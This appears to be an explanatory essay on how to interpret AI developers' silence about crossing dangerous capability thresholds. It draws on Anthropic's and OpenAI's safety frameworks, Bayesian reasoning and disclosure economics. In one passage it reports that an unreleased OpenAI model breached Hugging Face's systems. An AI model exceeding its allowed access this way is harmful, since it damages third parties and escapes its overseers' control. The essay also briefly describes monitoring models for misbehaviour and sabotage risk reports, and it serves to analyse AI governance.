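# What AI Developers' Silence About Dangerous Capability Thresholds Reveals

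## What is a capability threshold, and what counts as silence about one?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer describes abilities that would make its models dangerous on a large scale, and sets out what it will do once a model has one of them. Each such description is a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, but that only nine of these contained capability thresholds. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none.

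The frameworks share what a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), calls an "if-then" structure. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under this structure, if a model turns out to have the ability in question, the developer has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough before releasing the model or, in some cases, training it further. A model can be over a capability threshold and on sale at the same time, because the threshold concerns what the model could do without safeguards.

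A firm makes a declaration when it states publicly that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it will act as if the model had. Declarations bring burdensome duties, and firms often don't make one. Outsiders then have to decide what the absence of a declaration means, which depends on what the threshold covers, how the firm tests for it, and what the firm has said instead.

### Three thresholds

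For biological weapons, take the lower of the two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. (The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design them.)

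OpenAI grades cyberattack ability as High or Critical, with Critical the higher grade. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

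The threshold for automating AI research is the most intricate, and Anthropic allows two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as one year's progress equalling two years' at the baseline rate. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an eighteenfold one. The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly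 account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. A forecast of the doubling is enough, because Anthropic can either "observe or expect" it.

For each of the three thresholds, two careful people with the same data could disagree about whether a model has crossed it. "Significantly help" has no number attached, and neither does "many" well-defended systems. The research threshold does have a number, but applying it means estimating how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

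The frameworks also cover different risks. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattack, and METR's 2025 survey lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta. If a firm has no threshold for a risk, the lack of a declaration about it is not evidence of anything. The wording of thresholds also changes. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) recorded a clearer definition of the AI research threshold in April 2026 and a revised threshold for novel biological weapons in May. "Below the threshold" therefore always means below the threshold as worded on a particular date.

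### How firms test, and where the results appear

Developers cannot ethically run a complete test of whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, so they use substitute tests. According to METR, developers testing for biological risks work with experts to write questions about dangerous work, then compare the model's long answers with those of specialists. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, included uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices, and tests of whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. Google DeepMind (2025) combines what it calls early-warning evaluations with a wider assessment of what the model can do and whether the risk is acceptable.

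The firm's own staff then have to judge from the test results whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and makes recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the company's risk assessment.

The tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model that scores high on questions about pathogens may be less help to a novice in a real laboratory than its score suggests. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk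 of having badly underestimated its models was low.

Most results reach the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety decisions. System cards can change after release. OpenAI (2026) released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September and amended the system card on 22 and 29 September. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which assesses catastrophic risk across the whole company and can cover models the public has never used.

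Anthropic can follow its reporting timetable fully and still know of a risk that it hasn't yet disclosed. Its risk report describes the position on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, if the firm determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30-day rule does not mention biological weapons, for which the duty to publish a separate analysis begins when the firm releases a model.

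Whether a developer seems to have said nothing depends partly on how widely someone has looked, because statements also appear in less obvious places. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to say that it had met its AI research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, looked for a separate announcement in the company's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. Someone who had read only the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, would have concluded that Anthropic denied meeting the threshold. The two documents are consistent, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

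### What an outsider may see

OpenAI's public position on Astra changed twice within a month. Before 7 August 2026, the company had not told the public whether the model was Critical for cyberattack. That day it announced that it could not rule this out, a conclusion it had reached the night before. This was a precautionary declaration, because OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work that didn't yet meet them without having found that the model met the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, it made a declaration in the full sense, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold."

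Readers learn from the August statement that OpenAI's tests had failed to show the model was below the threshold. OpenAI could still have thought the model probably hadn't crossed it, and further testing could have shown that it was below. In the September statement, OpenAI reports what it believes about the model itself.

An explicit denial is a public statement that a model remains below a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic repeated the denial for newer models in its August risk report, with a similar warning quoted by SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, that "we are less confident in this assessment".

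An admission of this kind rests on much the same sort of evidence as a precautionary declaration, since in both cases the tests no longer clearly rule out a crossing. The firms differ in where they put the burden of proof. OpenAI treated a crossing it could not exclude as grounds for acting as if one had happened. Anthropic continued to deny a crossing and to hold that the threshold's duties had not begun, though it did choose to write a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is part of what a crossing would have required. As evidence about the model, rather than about the firm's policy, a heavily qualified denial and a precautionary declaration are probably closer together than their labels suggest.

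A developer can also use one rating to declare that a model has crossed one threshold and deny that it has crossed the next, as OpenAI did when it rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyberattack.

Silence is least informative when the firm makes no statement at all. The firm may not have tested the model, or may not have finished testing it. It may have a good result it saw no reason to publish, a bad result, or a result it is holding for its next scheduled report.

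A denial carries more information than saying nothing, because it can be publicly shown to be wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, concluded that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the research threshold. METR could disagree because Anthropic had given an answer and its reasons. A firm that says nothing gives a reviewer no claim to test. Still, both are non-declarations, since in neither case has the developer declared that a threshold was crossed, and "silence" in the wide sense includes both.

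### Three states behind a non-declaration

If a firm has not declared that its model crossed a threshold, the model may be below the threshold, or it may be above it, in which case the firm may or may not know.

A firm can cross a threshold without knowing it if it has not tested yet, if it tested badly, or if the evidence arrives late. Late evidence is a particular problem for AI research, where a faster trend shows up only after the work behind it is done. Anthropic warned investors in the first version of its prospectus, in October 2026, that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Zinner noticed that a week later the company added that this had already happened. A significant acceleration can still fall short of a doubling. Candour doesn't help when a firm has missed a crossing, because it has nothing to reveal, but better testing might.

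When the firm does know, the testing has worked and only disclosure is missing. The silence may be innocent, for example if the firm is still inside its 30 days, or it may be concealment. The firm may also change the threshold so that the same model falls below it again. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger thezvi expects that a leading developer whose model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event.

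A firm's denial that its model has crossed a threshold is true if the model is below it, an honest mistake if the firm has missed a crossing, and a lie if the firm knows of one. The boundaries between these states are blurry. METR thought it plausible that a crossing had happened in July, yet most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. It seems most useful to say that a firm "knows" once the people with authority to decide the question have concluded that the model has crossed the threshold. By this definition, a firm may not know even if many of its engineers are worried.

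### Bayes' rule in odds form

Working out what silence means under this kind of uncertainty calls for a rule for changing one's mind by the right amount. Bayes' rule is that rule, and it is simplest when written with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is

$$\text{odds after the observation} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

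where the likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. At exactly 1 the observation tells you nothing.

Suppose a friend is coming by train and has promised to text if it is late. The train is late one day in five, so the odds of lateness are 1 to 4, or 0.25. She remembers to text 70% of the time when the train is late, and never texts when it is on time. No text has come. The probability of getting no text is 0.3 if the train is late and 1 if it is on time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, a probability of about 7%. Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 100 days, the train is late on 20. She sends no text on 6 of those days or on any of the other 80, so the train is late on 6 of the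 86 days without a text.

If the friend is more forgetful and texts on only one late day in ten, the ratio is 0.9, and silence lowers the probability of a late train only slightly, from 20% to about 18%. Suppose this forgetful friend also likes to share good news, and texts "on time!" on half the days when the train is punctual. Silence then has a probability of 0.9 if the train is late and 0.5 if it is on time, so the ratio is 1.8 and silence raises the probability of a late train from 20% to 31%.

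## What does declaring a threshold crossed oblige a firm to do?

Outsiders can learn something from a firm's silence only if the firm would probably have disclosed crossing a threshold. Firms are less likely to disclose a crossing when doing so is burdensome, and much of the burden comes from duties they wrote for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have attached quite different duties to a crossing.

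Neither company's framework is a contract. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and both companies cover their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. A frontier safety framework can therefore bind a firm only weakly. If the firm has written, without conditions, that it will do something, outsiders can point to a breach when it doesn't. Much of the text in both frameworks is weaker than that because it states plans, expectations and goals.

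### The duties as written

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI rates a model High for biology or cyberattack, it must have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, along with security controls. A High rating for self-improvement requires only the security controls.

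A Critical rating in any of the three areas makes the duties apply earlier, since OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had not worked out what Critical safeguards would be when it published the framework. The instruction for all three areas is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified some.

That is a promise to stop only until OpenAI writes a standard, and OpenAI itself judges whether the standard is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's post on the 2025 revision, similarly objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

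For each threshold, Anthropic lists separately what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. If a model crosses the lower biological threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain its "ASL-3 protections" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on who is exempt from the filters, rewards for finding ways around them, and security measures. If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend the same protections to more kinds of use and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon.

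Anthropic's plans for itself differ most from its recommendations for the industry on automated AI research. It thinks a developer past that threshold should be able to argue strongly that not even a team backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer should also be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could get significant help from the models in causing one. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish what it finds. It says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry recommendations.

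The research threshold creates one much firmer duty. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
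|---|---|---|
| What does a crossing trigger? | Biology: ASL-3 protections, extended to more uses for novel weapons. AI research: security, logging and alignment projects, plus outside review of heavily redacted risk reports | High: security controls and, for biology and cyberattack, safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide and a board committee oversees |
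| Which way does the burden of proof run? | For AI research, Anthropic treats the threshold as met once it determines that it has been | If automated tests stay under preset scores, the advisory group may conclude that the model is below; it can also ask for deeper tests |
| Must the firm publish and argue for a denial? | Yes, in a risk report every three to six months, for the models the report has to cover | It publishes test results and the reasons for its decision with major releases |
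| May the firm revise the threshold? | Yes, with board approval; it must publish and log the change by the day it takes effect | Yes; it reviews its risk categories periodically |

The meaning of a firm's silence depends heavily on the burden of proof. Under version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". So a non-declaration implied that Anthropic had made and accepted a case that the model was below the threshold. Version 3.4 has no such general rule. For the research threshold, a non-declaration now implies only that Anthropic has not concluded that a model crossed it.

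OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical, so OpenAI must act internally before it is certain. But the framework ties disclosure to major deployments, so it did not require the August 2026 announcement about Astra, which was still unreleased. A model that OpenAI never releases could apparently stay over a threshold indefinitely without the framework requiring disclosure. Anthropic has less room to stay silent, because each of its risk reports must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and must cover the riskiest models in internal use.

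### What a declaration costs

OpenAI's experience with Astra gives the most detailed view of the burdens of declaring a threshold crossed. However, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI tightened its controls in response to both Astra and the breach, so it is hard to tell which burdens resulted from each.

Security work was a large part of the burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes moving research jobs into stronger isolation, cutting risky ones off from the internet and watching models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Some of this would have happened without any declaration, but the finding about Astra on 7 August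 added one identifiable requirement, to monitor every use of Astra with tools and not only its training and evaluation. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards at this level but lets it choose them.

The declaration also brought delay. OpenAI told Axios, in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and so were many research jobs involving Astra. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet some Astra training was already running again under the new controls, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement.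 For a framework whose instruction at this level is to halt development, that is a fairly short delay. (Strictly, the instruction may not have applied until the full declaration of 1 September.)

Limits on deployment continue to cost money after release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and could slow or stop a customer's task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action, but for a business using the model through its programming interface, the task would stop. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of a model rated High or Critical for cyberattack, but leaves their strictness to judgment.

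Reporting duties are light by comparison. OpenAI must add information about its safeguards to what it publishes about a model beyond its High threshold, and Anthropic may have to open a redacted risk report to outside review. The main drawback of these duties for the firms is probably that they give critics something specific to check.

The frameworks don't quantify how declaring a threshold crossed affects a company's reputation. By declaring, the company tells customers, regulators and investors that it has built something dangerous, but it can also advertise its model. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI introduced Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and then reported that it was Critical. Customers with systems to defend have reason to pay for skill at finding security flaws, but there is no such market for helping a novice make a biological weapon. Declaring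 may well therefore do more reputational harm for biology than for cyberattack.

Several of these burdens are much heavier the first time. In its explanation of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic said it had been able to put ASL-3 safeguards in place with a reasonable burden on its operations, and it has kept them since May 2025. Declaring that one more model needs them should add little to that burden. A company with no safeguards ready for a threshold has much more to lose by declaring it crossed, so its silence is weaker evidence that its models haven't crossed it.

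### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's central promise was that, whatever its rivals did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It repeated this promise in version 2.2 of its policy, the last before the rewrite. The promise was vaguest about the most demanding safeguards. Anthropic expected models past its upper biological threshold to need "ASL-4" safeguards, but it had not yet specified most of them.

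Version 3.0 replaced the promise with three things. First, it separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Second, Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grading itself against them. These goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. Third, Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, with binding requirements for their timing and contents. It must explain in them why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, but it doesn't have to stop at any particular level of risk.

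Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The second is that the strictest safeguards may be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

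The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, broadly accepted this reasoning. Its review, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the roadmap and risk reports as valuable for transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. The reviewers worry that other firms will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but on balance they prefer honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

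*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, adds that the old promise was never as firm as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, declaring a threshold crossed obliged the company to do less before 2026 than the text implied, and the rewrite reduced that obligation by less than a comparison of the two texts would suggest.

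### Do cheaper declarations make silence more telling?

Reducing the burden of declaring a crossing makes silence better evidence that none has happened, because a firm that can declare one and carry on working has less reason to hide it. But Anthropic also dropped the rule that it must treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, which makes its silence weaker evidence. Under the old rule, even doubt led to a declaration, or at least to stronger safeguards that outsiders would probably notice.

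Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a crossing at 20%, or odds of 0.25, before hearing anything.

| Regime | Chance of declaring if the model has crossed | Chance of declaring if it has not | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of a crossing after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly, must rule out a crossing, firm follows the rule | 90% | 30% | 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14 | 3% |
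| Costly, must rule out a crossing, firm bends the rule | 60% | 20% | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 11% |
| Cheap, declares only on a positive finding | 70% | 0% | 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 | 7% |

Silence is most reassuring when a firm follows a demanding rule. If the firm bends that rule, for instance by convincing itself that it has shown a model to be below the threshold, silence under a less demanding rule is better evidence. The effect of Anthropic's rewrite of its rules therefore depends on whether it would have kept its old promises when they became burdensome.

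Anthropic applied the safeguards for the lower biological threshold even though it could not say for certain whether its models had crossed it, which is evidence that a firm would do what that threshold requires. There has been no comparable test for the upper thresholds, and Anthropic says their requirements were very hard for a firm to meet alone. The two cases should therefore not be treated alike. Silence about the lower thresholds was probably more informative under the old policy, but for the upper ones the less demanding new policy may be an improvement.

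### When competitors move ahead

Both frameworks tie a firm's duties to what its rivals do. Anthropic lists two situations in which it would delay development or release as needed. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic would then require itself to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then match or exceed their precautions.

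Anthropic has no commitment to delay in the case between these, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. It says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover. But the rewrite was meant to prepare for this kind of race, so the firmest promises apply where Anthropic thought they would least harm its position. If it defends going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk others already pose, it must publish an analysis of the competition. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, must also approve the risk report.

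OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Even without such a change, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in the ordinary procedure for approving a release, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge that step publicly.

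These clauses relax the safeguards but don't change the thresholds. In principle they should make a firm more willing to declare a crossing, because it can do so and still compete. They also make one firm's silence a problem for the others. OpenAI can't confirm that a rival's model is High if the rival says nothing about it. Anthropic can't easily tell whether it is in the lead, and concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know.

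### Moving the threshold instead

A firm that finds a threshold inconvenient can also rewrite it, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to do. Anthropic instead attributes its own changes to preset levels that proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

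Some of the timing fits the charge. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its ASL-3 safeguards, which it first activated that month, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a few employees able to steal a model made little difference. In February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's heavily qualified denial about its AI research threshold, its new policy dropped the test of automating an entry-level researcher's work and kept only a test of much faster AI progress. Part of the old duty survived, because risk reports must cover the new policy's separate entry for models that could sabotage the company's work.

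Other changes are harder to read as escapes. Anthropic's Version 3.0 set the threshold for novel weapons at significant help towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May 2026 Anthropic lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross, but also required that the model be able to stand in for a scarce specialist, which makes it harder. OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from its framework and moved nuclear weapons and self-replication to a list of research topics without thresholds. OpenAI gave reasons for each change. It said, for example, that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The framework gives no sign that a model was about to cross any of the dropped thresholds, though an outsider would have had trouble knowing.

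OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence against the charge. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which gave it an occasion to change the wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI nevertheless declared Astra Critical under the existing definition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it would like to require before continuing its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

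The two explanations are compatible, since vague thresholds are the easiest to change and changes to them are the easiest to defend. How to interpret a firm's silence depends on whether it has changed the threshold or the duty attached to it. A firm that has only lightened the duty has less reason to hide a crossing. If it has raised the threshold, a model that met the old description can now fall below the new one, and the firm can truthfully deny a crossing. Anthropic's dated change log lets outsiders partly check for this by comparing a new model with the old wording and asking whether the company would still have denied a crossing under it.

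## When does silence give everything away?

A firm that has crossed a dangerous capability threshold has reasons to keep quiet about it. If a firm well below the threshold can prove that it is, it gains by doing so, and the firms that stay silent then look worse. In 1981 two economists showed that under strict conditions this pressure leads every firm but the worst to disclose, and the audience correctly treats silence as the worst possible news. Economists call this result unravelling.

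### Unravelling among five sellers

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling apples in closed boxes that can hold from 0 to 100. The seller knows the number and may print it on the box, print something vaguer such as "at least three", or print nothing, but cannot lie. Grossman argues that a buyer should assume an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so. By the same reasoning, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven.

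In a simple example, five firms each sell one machine, and the machines are worth £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500. Buyers know these five values but not which firm has which machine. Any firm can prove its machine's value for free. For a silent firm's machine, buyers pay the average value of all the machines whose sellers are still silent.

| Machines with silent sellers | Price of a machine if its seller is silent | Who gains by proving its value? |
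|---|---|---|
| £100, £200, £300, £400, £500 | £300 | The £400 and £500 firms |
| £100, £200, £300 | £200 | The £300 firm |
| £100, £200 | £150 | The £200 firm |
| £100 | £100 | Nobody |

The last firm never says anything, and buyers know exactly what it is selling.

The firms don't need to go through these rounds. Grossman proves that if sellers of different quality all make the same statement, they all get the same price, which is less than the best of them could get by proving its quality. That seller will therefore prove its quality, so no group of mixed quality can last. Buyers only have to work out who would profit from saying nothing, so they don't need any experience of the seller.

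Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data, and notes that the model also fits a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The result fails if the buyer resolves to ignore everything the salesman says, because the salesman then has no reason to say anything useful, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act on any relevant report.

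Grossman asked whether laws that force sellers to disclose add anything to laws against lying. Under these conditions, they don't. If the conditions held for AI developers, outsiders could learn which models had crossed a threshold without anyone having to declare it.

### From machines to thresholds

The argument applies to AI with the model's distance below a threshold in place of the machine's value. In an example with five developers, four have models that are 18 months, 12 months, six months and one month of progress away from crossing, and the fifth has a model that has already crossed. Regulators and customers treat each silent developer as if it were as dangerous as the average silent one. The developer with 18 months to spare therefore publishes proof first, to avoid being treated as more dangerous than it is. This raises the average danger of those still silent, so the next safest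 publishes too, and so on until only the developer that has crossed is silent. If regulators and customers care only whether a model has crossed, the argument is shorter, because each of the four only has to prove that its model is below the threshold.

Suppose that 20 models in every 100 have crossed, and that their developers never say so. If all 80 developers below the threshold prove it, every silent developer has a model that has crossed. If only a share $v$ of them can prove it, the likelihood ratio of silence is

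$$\frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{crossed})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{below})} = \frac{1}{1-v}$$

If 90% of the developers below the threshold can prove they are below it, the other 8 are silent alongside the 20 above it, so the chance that a silent developer's model has crossed is 20 in 28, or 71%. The chance falls to 33% if half can prove it, and to 22% if only one in ten can, which is barely above the 20% chance before taking silence into account.

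In these examples, silence makes it more likely that the firm has crossed a threshold. Silence is reassuring when only firms with bad news would speak. Unravelling requires firms that like to report good news, as does the friend on the train who also likes to text "on time!".

### Do the conditions hold for AI developers?

The seller in Grossman's example knows how many apples he has, but AI developers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattack. A firm may be silent because it doesn't know, and it might even prefer not to find out.

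Buyers must also know that the seller has counted. Otherwise, they can't conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Frontier safety frameworks help for released models. OpenAI's, for example, commits it to publishing test results with major releases, so readers can presume that it has results for those models. For an unreleased model, outsiders may not know that the model exists, let alone whether anyone has tested it. Milgrom's version is more demanding, since the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom concedes that this is an extreme assumption, and no outsider could verify such a statement from an AI developer without very deep access to the company.

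Silence gives everything away only if disclosure also has no drawbacks. Proving that a model is below a threshold takes staff time, and publishing the details of a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon. Drawbacks like these allow some firms with fairly good news to stay silent.

The argument also needs an audience that agrees about what counts as good news, just as every apple buyer wants more apples. Biological weapons fit this condition best, because almost everyone would prefer a model to be below the threshold. Cyberattack and automated AI research are less clear, because the same ability can be a selling point. Some readers of Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, may well pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. If the audience prizes capability, unravelling works in reverse, so firms past the threshold want to prove it and silence suggests that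 a firm is behind. When investors and regulators are both listening, a firm may stay silent because any announcement would please one and alarm the other.

### Can a firm prove that it is below a threshold?

Unravelling depends most on whether claims can be proved. Grossman distinguishes claims that a third party can easily check from those too vague to check. A diamond seller can state a stone's weight, and anyone with a scale can confirm it. But nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" has no agreed meaning.

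Some of the claims developers make about thresholds are easier to verify than others. Anyone with the model and the questions can check a reported test score by running the test again. The claim that a model would not "significantly help" a science graduate to make a weapon is harder to verify. Claims about the AI research threshold are harder still, because its baseline can't be observed.

More precise wording would help, but the deeper problem is that tests of ability set minimums. If a model breaks into a well-defended system, it can do at least that much. A failure proves much less, since the testers may have prompted it badly. Grossman's seller can prove that a box holds at least three apples by taking three out, but to prove that it holds at most three, the seller would have to empty the box in front of the buyer. Nobody knows how to show everything a model can do. Unravelling works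 because firms with good news can prove it, but a firm can often prove that its model has a dangerous capability more easily than that it lacks one.

A firm whose model is far below a threshold can still come close to proving that it is below, by showing that the model fails at basic steps any weapon would require. Anthropic's quick biology tests worked roughly this way until its models began passing most of them. The share of firms able to prove they are below, $v$ in the formula, therefore probably shrinks as models approach the threshold, which makes silence weaker evidence of a crossing. If $v$ fell from 90% to 10% while the share of models that had crossed stayed the same, the probability that a silent firm's model had crossed would fall from 71% to 22%.

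Giving outsiders access doesn't always establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's review of Anthropic's research threshold, for example, was inconclusive. But that threshold is probably the hardest to check, and outside testers should find it easier to agree on whether a cyberattack worked.

True, checkable claims can still mislead a reader who has limited time. In a second model by Milgrom, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. The same assumption seems sensible when reading a system card whose developer chose which tests to feature.

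When buyers can't verify quality, Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which everyone can observe. Buyers will then suspect any maker that offers less than full cover. A developer can't offer full cover against a catastrophe, but it could make a promise about a smaller event. For instance, it could agree to withdraw a model if an outside team gets it to complete a task on an agreed list. A firm that knew its model was above the threshold would have more to lose from this promise than one confident that its model was below it.

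### Are audiences sceptical enough?

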